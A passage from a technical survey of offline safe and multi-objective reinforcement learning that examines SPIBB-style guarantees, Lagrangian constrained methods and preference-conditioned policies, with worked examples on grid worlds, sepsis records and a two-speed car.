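For a grid of 100 states with four actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is 78.3. Reducing the error to 1, half the largest possible difference between two probability distributions, therefore takes about 157 visits to a state-action pair. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 15,700. The largest logs in the experiment had 2,000 trajectories of at most 200 steps, or at most 1,000 visits per pair if spread evenly. With 1,000 visits the error is about 0.4, so a policy could move about 13 percentage points of probability from one action to another if ε = 0.1, and 0.0025 points if ε = 0.00002.

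The proof also has a gap. MO-SPIBB relies on Soft-SPIBB's theorem for advantageous policies, whose error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality applies to averages of independent quantities, but Scholl and colleagues point out that a value computed from an estimated model is not such an average. They repair the theorem by estimating Q₀ from the average of the recorded returns, which must be independent. MO-SPIBB computes its advantages from the estimated model instead, so the repaired theorem does not cover the published algorithm.

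Soft-SPIBB had a second theorem for policies that need not be advantageous. It assumes that the error at the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times the error at the current one. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which a state leads to one of n others with equal probability. Each of those gets about 1/n of the visits, so its error is about √n times as large. With γ above 0.71, two successors are enough to break the assumption. On a standard set of random test problems, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 where the assumption held.

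### How much data a useful guarantee needs

Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantees on Wet Chicken, a problem with 25 states in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. They allowed the new policy to be worth up to 8 less than the logging policy, which was worth 29.5. They calculated that SPIBB would need a threshold N∧ of 1,832,114 to guarantee this. That figure corresponds to δ = 0.95, and the formula gives about 2.07 million for their stated δ of 0.05. When they tuned N∧ for performance instead, the best value was 7. With that value, the guarantee allows a loss of over 4,000, although no return in this problem exceeds 80.

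The repaired version of Soft-SPIBB produced a usable policy. With a log of a million steps, the worst 1% of 10,000 runs averaged 32.1, which is better than the logging policy. But the method could guarantee only 21.5, close to the 20.7 that a boat moving at random scores. The guarantee held in every run, but it greatly understated how safe the policies were.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens SPIBB's bound without changing the algorithm. It treats a transition with many possible outcomes as a chain of yes-or-no steps, whose probabilities take fewer records to estimate than a whole distribution. The required number of records then grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than linearly. In one test problem, the policy started to improve with about half as much data. But with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and values between −1 and 1, guaranteeing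 a loss of at most 0.1 still takes over 10 million records of each state-action pair.

Knowledge about the environment can further reduce the data needed. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the records of state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities. If engineers could show that fast driving has the same incident rate on the ring road as in the city, the two fast ring-road trips would join a pool of 200, well above a threshold of 50. Pooling works for any weights w. Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that the best policy would never take. An operator would have to repeat that step whenever the weights change, because the best policy depends on the rewards. Together, their techniques reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude.

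*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) gives a bound that grows with the number of well-recorded state-action pairs rather than all pairs. This helps when the logging policy visited only a small part of the environment. In *Deep SPI* (2025), Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke extend the theory to neural networks by keeping each update close to the current policy. However, their algorithm gathers new data as it learns, which is impossible with a fixed log.

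### Ten mixtures and one safety set

Satija and colleagues also built a multi-objective version of HCPI, called MO-HCPI. It uses importance sampling to compute a lower bound for each of the d objectives at error level δ/d, and it returns a policy only if every bound is at least as high as the logging policy's average return in the data. They prove that the probability of returning a policy that violates a constraint is at most δ.

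The proof covers testing one policy, but the algorithm tests up to ten. It finds a candidate on the training data and mixes it with the logging policy, whose share ranges from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Then it tests the mixtures on the same safety set and returns the best one that passes. The chance of a false certificate can therefore reach 10δ, which is 1 when δ = 0.1, as in the experiments. The real rate is probably much lower because the mixtures are so similar.

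An operator can fix this by testing each objective of each mixture at δ/(10d), which is 0.005 for two objectives. The original HCPI avoids the problem by choosing α on the training data and running a single test.

MO-HCPI still relies on two approximations. Its experiments used a t-test, and its baseline is an estimate of the logging policy's performance from the recorded data. If the logging policy happened to do badly in that data, a worse policy can pass the safety test.

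*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses between two actions in each state, but abstains and uses the logging policy's choice where the evidence is unclear. It then runs a single test of the combined policy on separate data. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the logging policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. If users had different weights, each resulting policy would need its own test.

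### Results on 100 grid worlds

In Satija and colleagues' first experiment, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each cell is a pit with probability 0.3. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step that doesn't reach it. A second reward counts the steps spent in pits. Moves fail with a probability that varies by cell and direction.

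Each logging policy was a mixture of the best policy and random moves, with the best policy making up between 10% and 90% of the mixture. The logs had 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. Satija and colleagues ran 12 combinations of weights and logging policy on 100 random grids, for 1,200 runs at each log size. They counted a run as a failure if the new policy did any worse than the logging policy on either reward.

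Maximising the weighted reward alone failed often at every log size. Adding the advantage constraints without the budget helped with large logs, but this version still failed often with small ones because the estimated advantages were unreliable. MO-HCPI and MO-SPIBB with ε = 0.1 stayed below the 10% failure rate at all four log sizes. MO-SPIBB failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1.

These results are good evidence that the budget works on grids like these, but they don't guarantee it, because the bound rules out nothing at ε = 0.1. The failure rate is also an average over 12 combinations, so it can hide a weighting that fails more often than the rest.

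Satija and colleagues also tuned the settings on one grid, where they could measure the true returns, then applied them to the 100 test grids. With tuning, MO-SPIBB improved more on the logging policy than MO-HCPI did, and its failure rate stayed below 10%. An operator with only a log cannot tune ε this way. With more than 17 objectives, both algorithms became so conservative that returning the logging policy was usually the best option.

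### Results on sepsis records

In the second experiment, Satija and colleagues grouped the conditions of the 20,954 sepsis patients into 750 states and their treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The other was −10 for any treatment with fewer than ten records in that state. The table gives doubly robust estimates for three weightings of the two rewards. "Unconstrained" policies maximise the weighted reward alone.

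| Weights on survival and common practice | Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1 and 0 | Unconstrained | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1 and 0 | MO-SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1 and 1 | Unconstrained | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 1 | MO-SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 1 | Unconstrained | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 1 | MO-SPIBB | 76.1 | 0.07 |

MO-SPIBB met both constraints under all three weightings, according to these estimates. The unconstrained policy broke one whenever a weight was zero.

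In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors. The unconstrained policy that considered only survival recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, often in large doses, while MO-SPIBB with equal weights (the paper calls the program S-OPT) recommended them in 93. The treatments chosen by the survival-only policy had an average of 5.3 records per state, compared with 61 for those chosen by MO-SPIBB and 138 for the clinicians' most common choices.

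None of these policies has been used to treat a patient, and Satija and colleagues say that the results do not make the policies ready for use. Every score is an off-policy estimate, and these estimates are least reliable for the policies that differ most from the clinicians' decisions. Because each death counts as −100, the survival-only policy would need about 99% of patients to survive to achieve its estimated return of 97.7, whereas 86% of the patients in the records survived.

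The low vasopressor count is also weak evidence that the deviation budget works. With equal weights, MO-SPIBB gives the same result when the budget is unlimited, so the change came from the second reward and the advantage constraints. Satija and colleagues also set δ to 1 and tuned only ε. With δ = 1, the guarantee holds with probability at least zero, so it provides no assurance about the sepsis policies.

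After tuning, a user who cares only about survival gets a lower estimated survival return (66.1) than one who cares equally about survival and common practice (86.8). The first user's reported policy has a budget of 0.01 and stays close to the clinicians' policy. A budget of 1 would have raised the return to 84.0, but it would also have raised the rare-treatment penalty to 15.5, above the clinicians' 13.6. The second user's weights already favour common treatments, so a large budget did no harm. The weights therefore affected how far the policy could move from the clinicians' policy, as well as the direction.

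### When every change makes something worse

In the slow/fast example, MO-SPIBB's comfort constraint allows a share of fast trips of at most 0.02 and its speed constraint requires at least 0.02, so only the logging policy satisfies both. A user who moves w from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore gets the same policy, however large the log is. The algorithm even rules out driving slowly on every trip, which would be safer, because the car would lose a little speed.

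The general requirement permits a loss of ζ on each objective, and with ζ = 0.05 the share of fast trips could range from 0 to 0.07. But the linear program doesn't permit this loss. If the operator applied the constraint to incidents alone, users could choose to drive slower than the logging policy but never faster.

The grid worlds leave more room for improvement because their logging policies waste moves. An agent that wanders less can both reach the goal sooner and spend less time in pits. When a logging policy has no such waste, any gain on one objective means a loss on another, and the weights have no effect.

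MO-SPIBB solves a separate program in each state, so it can reject policies that meet its own requirement. Suppose half the trips are on motorways, where fast driving has an incident rate of 0.05, and half are in towns, where the rate is 0.55. A car that drives fast on 4% of motorway trips and never in town would have the same overall speed and comfort as the logging policy, and its incident rate would fall from 0.0256 to 0.0206. It would be no worse on any objective, but MO-SPIBB rejects it because comfort falls on the motorway and the program cannot offset that with the gain in town.

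The comparison also depends on which policy the operator treats as the logging policy. Satija and colleagues assume a single known policy, though they note that SPIBB's bounds also work with an estimated one. If the log comes from many drivers, the estimate averages their behaviour. Suppose a fifth of the trips come from a driver who goes slow on all 20 stretches, and the other drivers go fast on 30% of stretches. The average policy and the log both have an average of 4.8 fast stretches per trip, but only 0.4% of the average policy's trips have no fast stretch, compared with 20% in the log. Haroon and Fleming select whole trajectories partly because real behaviour is correlated from step to step, and reweighting single transitions breaks that correlation.

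### A cost limit instead of a comparison

Satija and colleagues briefly describe an extension that gives users more flexibility. SPIBB bounds the difference in cost between the new policy and the logging policy, and the analyst can bound the logging policy's cost directly from the log. Adding the two gives an upper bound on the new policy's cost, which the operator can compare with a fixed limit. If the bound exceeds that limit, the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

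For the car, let half of δ = 0.05 cover each part. The logging policy's incident rate is 0.0256 in the log, and Hoeffding's margin is 0.0136, so the first part is 0.039. Moving a share m of trips from slow to fast adds an estimated 0.28m, with a margin of 0.13m for the errors in the two incident rates. The bound is

cost ≤ 0.039 + 0.41m,

which stays under 0.10 up to m ≈ 0.15. If the operator drops the constraints on comfort and speed, a user who wants speed can have a car that drives fast on about 17% of trips instead of 2%. A user who prefers comfort can have one that never does. The bound holds for all these cars at once, so the weights matter again and the guarantee survives when they change.

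The extension works here because each trip is a single decision. In a sequential problem, such as a 100-state grid with four actions and γ = 0.99, SPIBB needs about 25 million records of each state-action pair to bring its error term below v_max, or about 5 million with the logarithmic bound of Wienhöft and colleagues. With any realistic log, the algorithm would return No Solution Found.

With a fixed limit, the operator also cannot assume that the logging policy is a safe fallback. If a user lowers the car's limit to 0.03, the method cannot certify any policy, because its bound is about 0.036 even for a car that always drives slow. The logging policy is under that limit, but the operator cannot show this with the bound. If the limit is 0.025, the logging policy exceeds it, so an algorithm that returns the logging policy when in doubt would return an unsafe car.

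In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) criticise SPIBB for relying on a safe logging policy. They add an absolute safety requirement by computing from the log which actions the improved policy may use. In most of their tests, this prevented unsafe policies and improved average performance, especially with small logs.

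## Constrained decision processes and Lagrange multipliers

Safe policy improvement constrains the new policy relative to the old one, whereas a constrained Markov decision process only limits cost. Most algorithms turn this limit into a penalty on cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The right multiplier depends on the user's preference weights, so a multiplier that keeps one user's car within the limit can let another user's car far exceed it.

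### The Lagrangian

For preference weights w, the problem is

maximise score_w(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ limit.

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the price per unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = score_w(π) + λ · (limit − cost(π)).

With λ fixed, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise L by using a modified reward, the weighted reward minus λ times the cost. The difficulty is finding λ. Suppose π is chosen first, and then λ is chosen to minimise L. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If the cost is below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the score. Choosing π to maximise L in this order is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem. Algorithms solve the dual problem, which reverses the order by choosing λ first and then π.

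Strong duality means that both versions have the same value. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) gives two conditions under which it holds. First, the operator must be allowed to mix policies by drawing one at random before each trajectory and following it to the end. Costs and scores then average, so the achievable pairs form a convex set. Second, some policy's cost must be below the limit by a margin φ > 0 (Slater's condition). For the car, always driving slow has a cost of 0.02 against a limit of 0.10, so φ = 0.08.

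The margin also caps the multiplier. Let λ* be the multiplier that solves the dual, S* the best score within the limit, and π₀ the policy with the margin. No policy can push L(π, λ*) above S*, so

score(π₀) + λ*φ ≤ S*, and hence λ* ≤ (S* − score(π₀))/φ.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, λ* is at most 1/φ, which is 12.5 for the car. Ko and colleagues prove this bound for several constraints at once.

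### The primal-dual loop

A typical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the modified reward at the current λ.
2. Estimate that policy's cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero.
4. Store the policy and go back to step 1.

After enough rounds, it returns a uniform mixture of all the stored policies. The table shows a run of the loop for a user with w = 0.9. The run starts from λ = 0, changes λ by five times the excess cost, and uses the true incident rates.

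| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Fast | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | Fast | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | Slow | 0.02 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | Fast | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 3.6 | Slow | 0.02 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3.2 | Slow | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | Fast | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 3.8 | Slow | 0.02 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | Slow | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 3.0 | Slow | 0.02 | 2.6 |

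Round 12 starts from λ = 2.6, like round 5, so the last seven rows repeat forever. Two of every seven rounds are fast, and this share, 28.6%, is exactly the largest share of fast trips that the limit allows. The loop never settles on one policy. Only the average over its rounds solves the problem, and it gets there slowly because the first three rounds are fast. The mixture's cost is still about 0.107 after 100 rounds and is under 0.101 after 1,000.

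### Why the answer is a mixture

For this user, always driving fast is best at any λ below 2.86, and always driving slow is best at any λ above it. At 2.86 the two tie, and so does every mixture of them, so even an operator who knows the right value of λ and maximises the modified reward perfectly can't tell from it how often to drive fast. No fixed weighting of speed, comfort and incidents makes driving fast on 28.6% of trips the unique best policy.

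State-augmented constrained reinforcement learning avoids this problem by adding the multiplier to the policy's observations and updating it during operation. In effect, the car keeps running the loop on the road, driving fast until λ passes 2.86 and then slowly until λ drops back. The method requires cost measurements after deployment, and it holds only the long-run average cost at the limit.

An optimal policy usually needs little randomness. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) shows that with S states and I cost limits, some optimal policy uses at most S + I state-action pairs. With one limit, that policy has to choose at random in at most one state. But the loop's output is a mixture of whole policies, and on trips with 20 stretches it would make two trips in seven fast from start to finish. To get a single randomised policy,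 Chen and colleagues average how often each policy visits each state and action, then calculate the action probabilities from that average.

Deploying only the last policy loses the guarantee. For the car, the last policy is either always slow, which is slower than the constraint requires, or always fast, which has three times the permitted incident rate. An operator who stops at an arbitrary round after the fourth gets the fast policy two times in seven. The incident rate averaged over many operators is within the limit, but each operator runs the same policy on a whole fleet.

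### The multiplier depends on the weights

For a car that drives fast with probability p, the Lagrangian is

L = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)p + λ(0.08 − 0.28p).

Each additional fast trip adds 2w − 1 to the score and 0.28λ to the penalty. The two balance at

λ* = (2w − 1)/0.28

for w above 0.5. Below that, the user prefers slow driving anyway and λ* is zero.

| Weight on speed (w) | λ* | Behaviour if λ stays at 0.71 | Cost |
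|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Always slow | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | Tie, so 28.6% fast is possible | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.79 | Always fast | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.86 | Always fast | 0.30 |

Suppose engineers tune λ to 0.71 for a user with w = 0.6 and then build it into the reward. If the user's w rises to 0.9, a fast trip gains 0.8 and incurs a penalty of only 0.2, so the car always drives fast and its cost is 0.30, above the limit of 0.10. Even a rise to w = 0.61 is enough to make the car always drive fast, because the gain is then 0.22, which exceeds the penalty.

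The multiplier is the score a user would gain if the limit rose by one unit, so it is higher for someone who cares a lot about speed and gains more from each additional permitted incident. Setting λ too high for a user's w does not compromise safety. If λ stays at 2.86 and w drops to 0.6, the car always drives slow and the user's score falls from 0.457 to 0.40. A fixed λ above 3.57 would keep the car safe at every w, but no user could ever get a fast trip.

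Many implementations cap λ, which causes a similar problem. With a cap of 2, the loop works for the car up to w = 0.78. At higher weights, λ climbs to the cap and stays there while the car drives fast on every trip. The theoretical cap of 1 + 1/φ, or 13.5 here, avoids this. It is high enough for every user as long as the weights sum to 1 and each objective lies between 0 and 1, because the margin φ depends only on costs.

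### Recomputing λ helps only if the cost estimate is right

Running the loop again whenever w changes would fix this in the table above, because the loop used the true incident rates there. With a log, step 2 uses estimates instead.

Suppose the 200 fast trips in the log happen to include 44 incidents instead of the expected 60. The estimated rate is then 0.22, and the loop allows fast driving on 0.08/0.20 = 40% of trips. It reports exactly 0.10 incidents per trip, but the true figure is 0.132. The multiplier does not reveal this error. For w = 0.9 it settles at 4.0, higher than the correct 2.86, because each fast trip appears to add fewer incidents and so needs a higher penalty per incident.

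Fewer than 1% of logs are that misleading, but smaller errors are routine, and the loop leaves no room for them because it uses up the whole limit. For example, an estimated rate of 0.27 for fast driving leads to 32% fast trips and a true cost of 0.11. The estimate is too low in about half of all logs, and the returned policy then exceeds the limit, so an operator who wanted δ = 0.05 gets a δ closer to 0.5.

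Pessimistic estimates correct most of this error. If the log contains the expected 60 incidents and the loop uses the exact binomial limits from the confidence set, it allows about 22% fast trips, as before, and the true cost is about 0.08. With the misleading log of 44 incidents, the upper limit for fast driving is 0.284, still below the true rate, and the true cost is about 0.103. That log is one of the few for which the bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

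The estimation error is harmless for users with w below 0.5, because their policy contains no fast trips, but the same error from the same log causes the policy to break the limit at another weight.

### What the offline theorems assume

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gave the first guarantee for the loop on a fixed log. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the method learns each policy by fitting its action values to the log and updates λ with a no-regret algorithm (one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice). The log must cover every policy, including those that switch to a different rule at each step. The class of functions used to represent action values must also satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that applying one value update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Adding functions to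 the class can break this condition, so a larger class does not necessarily help.

Hong and colleagues drop completeness. Their primal-dual-critic algorithm (PDCA) still needs coverage of every policy in its class, measured by C, the root mean square of the ratio between a policy's visiting frequencies and the log's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned mixture exceeds the limit by at most O(ε), and its score is within O(ε) of the best, if the log has on the order of

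C² · ln(…/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²)

records, where the logarithm also contains the sizes of the model classes. This improves on the 2019 bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a trillion at γ = 0.99. If the operator runs the algorithm with a limit tightened by O(ε), the mixture meets the original limit exactly.

These results give only rates, with an unspecified constant in the O(ε), so an operator can't turn them into a certificate. If the constant and the logarithm were both 1, the bound would require about 78 million trips for the car (C² = 50, φ = 0.08 and ε = 0.01). The bound is so large partly because the multiplier can reach 1/φ and magnifies every error in the estimated cost.

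The loop needs the log to cover every policy because step 3 depends on whether the current policy is over the limit. The final mixture drives fast on only 28.6% of trips, but in the first three rounds the current policy always drives fast. The log's effective sample size for that policy is 200 trips, compared with about 2,170 for the final mixture. A wrong estimate for that policy can move λ in the wrong direction, even though nobody will ever deploy it.

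Later methods avoid evaluating these intermediate policies by optimising over visiting frequencies directly in a linear program, and they need the log to cover only one optimal policy. Chen and colleagues restrict the search to policies whose visiting frequencies are at most ψ times the log's, where the operator chooses ψ. If ψ is at least C*, the coverage coefficient of the best policy within the limit, and the operator knows a Slater margin, their method returns a policy with no violation with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that the margin is necessary, because without it every algorithm has some problem on which its expected violation stays above a level that shrinks only as the inverse square root of the log's size.

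*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) extends the approach to very large state spaces where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Ko and colleagues handle general function classes and show that a restricted class can create false solutions, which look like an equilibrium between policy and multiplier but are not optimal. To rule these out, they assume the class contains the action values of every policy.

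| Method | What the log must cover | Guaranteed violation | Stated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le, Voloshin and Yue | Every policy, even with switching | Order ε | One reward |
| Hong and colleagues | Every policy in the class | Order ε, or zero with a tightened limit | One reward |
| Chen and colleagues | One optimal policy, with a known bound on C* | Zero | One reward |
| Hong and Tewari | One optimal policy | ε, or zero with a tightened limit and two covered policies | One reward |
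| Ko and colleagues | One optimal policy, with a known bound on C* | Order C*/√n | One reward |

Runzhe Wu and colleagues designed their pessimistic dual value iteration (2021) for several objectives. Hong and Tewari note that it allows more general constraints than their own method does, for fixed-length problems whose transition probabilities are a linear mixture.

### Covered at one weight, uncovered at another

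Each theorem in the table applies to a single reward, so an operator with adjustable weights has to apply the theorem separately to the weighted reward for each w. The Slater margin carries over from one w to the next, but coverage of the best policy has to be checked again for each w.

Without a cost limit, the car's C* jumps from 1.02 to 50 when w passes 0.5. With the limit, it rises only to 0.286/0.02 = 14.3, because the constraint keeps the policy closer to the log. Chen and colleagues require data in proportion to C*, so they require 14 times as much for users with w above 0.5 as for users below it. In Hong and Tewari's bound, which contains C* squared, the factor is 196. If the log had no fast trips, C* would be 1 for w below 0.5 and infinite above it.

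An assumed bound on C* can also become false without anyone noticing. Suppose an operator sets ψ = 5, which limits the search to cars that drive fast on at most 10% of trips. This is ample at w = 0.4, where the guarantee allows no violation. At w = 0.9 the best policy lies outside the search, and Chen and colleagues show that the permitted violation is then the score lost by the restriction, 0.8 × (0.286 − 0.10) ≈ 0.15. A user who changes w from 0.4 to 0.9 therefore weakens the guarantee from "under 0.10" to "under 0.25". Chen and colleagues also describe a version that doubles ψ until the results pass a check and stop improving, but it would have to start again for each w.

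In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) remark instead that most measures of coverage depend on the reward only mildly, if at all, so one error bound, loosened by a constant factor, can hold for many rewards. This is right for a fixed policy, whose visiting frequencies don't depend on the reward, and for a coefficient that covers all policies. But a coefficient for the best policy does depend on the reward, because the reward determines which policy is best. For the car without a limit, the constant factor between two rewards is 49.

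The older, stricter assumption therefore still holds when preferences change, because a log that covers every policy also covers the best one for each w. The newer theorems require much less data because the log has to cover only the policy they need, but this reduction depends on fixing one set of weights.

### O3SRL in practice

Chemingui and colleagues also built a practical version of the loop, called O3SRL. It avoids off-policy evaluation, which they consider too unstable to repeat in every round. Instead, it keeps a short list of multipliers, by default five values between 0 and 5, and chooses among them with a multi-armed bandit algorithm. In each round it draws one value, trains the policy for ten gradient steps on the reward with that penalty weight, and makes the value more likely to be drawn again if the policy did badly under it. It can use any standard offline algorithm for the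 training steps.

O3SRL was tested on eight simulated tasks from a public benchmark, in which robots earn rewards for running or circling quickly and incur costs for speeding or leaving a safe zone. The cost limit was a strict 5 per episode. O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, and on two of them it had the highest reward among the safe methods. A Lagrangian version of an older offline algorithm exceeded the limit on seven of the eight, with costs 7 to 30 times the limit. O3SRL also met a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks.

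At least one policy was unsafe, though the averages don't show it. On the task with a running drone, the mean cost over three training runs was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, those figures are possible only if two runs had almost no cost and the third had about twice the limit. An operator trains once and deploys the result, so they could deploy a policy like the third.

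O3SRL's theorem covers the average of all policies from training, but the software deploys the last one because storing every round's policy would take too much memory. The benchmark results suggest that using the last policy often works for neural networks, which change gradually and may settle on intermediate behaviour that the two-speed car cannot represent. However, these results were measured in a simulator and don't bound the cost of a policy that nobody has run.

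Two further experiments show how sensitive the results are to the multiplier. On a task with a circling drone, Chemingui and colleagues trained with each of the five multipliers held fixed. The cost was 2.47 times the limit with the third value and zero with the fourth, so the jump between unsafe and overcautious behaviour also occurs outside toy examples. They then varied the cap on λ. On the same task, a cap of 2 produced 13 times the permitted cost, a cap of 5 produced 0.23 times, and a cap of 10 produced no cost but a lower reward. This contradicts a remark in their derivation that any positive cap gives an equivalent problem. They compared the caps by running the policies in the simulator, which an operator with only a log cannot do. A cap that suits one set of preference weights may also be too low for the next.

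Methods with stronger theorems did not necessarily do better on the benchmark. Hong and colleagues ran PDCA with limits of 10, 20 and 40, and its average cost on four tasks was between 2.3 and 3.5 times the limit. The method of Ko and colleagues stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, but partly because it did very little. Its average reward was 0.30, compared with 0.68 for a leading method that slightly exceeded the limit on average, and its reward was close to zero on three tasks. Ko and colleagues also explain that each benchmark log merges trajectories from several expert policies trained under different cost limits. A log from a single cautious policy would give any of these methods less information to learn from.

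### When the system can explore

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove a cost guarantee that holds whichever preference a user chooses later. This section's other theorems don't provide one. Their algorithm, like the preference-free algorithm of Wu, Braverman and Yang, explores once and then uses the collected data to plan for each preference. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs while exploring and every policy it computes afterwards has an expected cost within the limit. "Zero violation" in the paper's title refers to this expected cost.

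The method needs a policy that is known to be strictly safe, and its cost. Whenever it wants to try a new policy, it computes a pessimistic upper bound U on the new policy's cost. If U exceeds the limit, it runs the safe policy instead in a share

(U − limit)/(U − safe cost)

of episodes. For the car, suppose the operator knows that slow driving has a cost of 0.02 but knows nothing about fast driving, so U = 1. The safe policy then runs 92% of the time and the car drives fast on 8% of trips. That is within the limit even if every fast trip ends in an incident. At this rate the car makes 200 fast trips in about 2,450 trips, compared with 10,000 under the logging policy. Once the bound on fast driving has dropped to 0.37, the share of fast trips can rise to 23%.

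If the operator knows a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm can estimate the cost by running that policy first, and the guarantee still holds. If the operator doesn't know a safe policy, this method can't avoid some violation during learning, but the total violation stays bounded however long learning lasts.

The safety argument uses only the confidence limits on costs and transitions, neither of which involves preferences. An operator with a fixed log and a known safe policy could therefore use the mixing rule, provided that the confidence limits are valid for the log. The operator would not get the guarantee that the result is close to the best policy, because that guarantee depends on exploration.

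## Policies that take the preference or cost limit as an input

The methods in the last two sections compute a new policy whenever a user changes the weights w. A service with thousands of users would rather use the log to train a single network that takes the weights or the cost limit as an input. This network outputs an action for every setting, including settings absent from the log, and never returns No Solution Found.

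### Training one network for every setting

The most common approach trains a network on the log by supervised learning. Suppose a robot's log contains a trajectory from a policy that weights speed at 0.8 and energy saving at 0.2. From some step onwards, that trajectory earned 900 points for speed and 300 for energy. The network receives the state at that step, the two weights and the two future returns, and learns to predict the action the robot took. At deployment, the user supplies the weights w, the operator requests high returns, and the network predicts an action that would fit a trajectory with those weights and returns.

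The operator has to request returns that can be achieved together. Yuan and colleagues first tried requesting the highest return in the log for every objective, but no robot can run fastest and save the most energy at once. Their system, MODULI, instead compares each trajectory only with others whose weights are almost identical and requests the best returns within that group. On one simulated robot, this change nearly doubled their main performance score.

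Other networks learn action values, which estimate the future return on each objective for a given state, action and w. The policy then chooses actions that have a high weighted value and resemble the logged ones.

### D4MORL and what its scores measure

Most of the experiments with changing weights use D4MORL, a benchmark that Zhu, Dang and Grover released in 2023. It contains trajectories from six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. Most of the two-objective tasks balance speed against energy, while one with a hopping robot balances running against jumping. An evolutionary algorithm trained policies for many different weightings, and each trajectory is labelled with the weights of the policy that produced it. The Expert version uses the best policy for each weighting. In the Amateur version, perturbed policies produce 65% of the behaviour.

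Yuan and colleagues call the original data Complete and made two other versions, each with 30% of the trajectories removed. They sorted the trajectories by their first preference weight. For the Shattered version, they cut the trajectories around three evenly spaced points, which leaves gaps in the middle of the range. For the Narrow version, they cut 15% from each end, so the users with the most extreme preferences are missing.

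Researchers use three scores. Hypervolume is the area or volume of the outcomes that at least one policy matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. Two policies with returns of (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a hypervolume of 5 from the origin, and adding a policy with returns of (2, 2) raises it to 6. Sparsity sums the squared gaps between neighbouring policies on each objective and divides by the number of gaps, so a lower value means the available trade-offs are closer together. Adding the third policy lowers sparsity from 8 to 2. Return deviation, which applies only to the missing preferences, is the average squared distance between a policy's returns and the returns that a separate network, trained on the complete Expert data, predicts for the same preference weights.

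None of the three metrics measures constraint violation. The D4MORL tasks have no separate cost, so a policy could break a speed limit at every step without lowering its score. Hypervolume can also miss failures on the objectives themselves. If the third policy earned only (0.5, 0.5), the hypervolume would stay at 5, because other policies already beat that outcome. It would also stay the same if the network gave two users each other's policies.

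### MODULI on missing preferences

MODULI plans with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into a new example. Each example is a sequence of future states, 4 or 32 steps long depending on the robot. The model generates a sequence that fits the requested weights and returns, and a second network predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next one in the plan.

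When Yuan and colleagues requested weights missing from the log, this model tended to produce the plan for the nearest weights that the log did contain. They therefore added sliding guidance. A further network, the slider, learns how the diffusion model's output f changes as the weights change:

slider(w) ≈ [f(w + Δ) − f(w − Δ)] / 2Δ,

where Δ is at most 0.001. This is an estimate of the slope of f. At deployment, MODULI starts from the nearest logged weights w₀ and moves to the requested w over ten denoising steps, adding a tenth of (w − w₀) times the slider's output at each step. If the robot's strides lengthen as the weight on speed rises within the log, the slider lengthens them further beyond it.

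The table compares the return deviation of MODULI and MORvS on Expert data, where a lower deviation is better. MORvS is an earlier and simpler network that also takes weights and target returns as inputs.

| Robot | MORvS, gaps in the middle | MODULI, gaps in the middle | MORvS, ends missing | MODULI, ends missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 160 | 140 | 370 | 250 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 70 | 290 | 170 |
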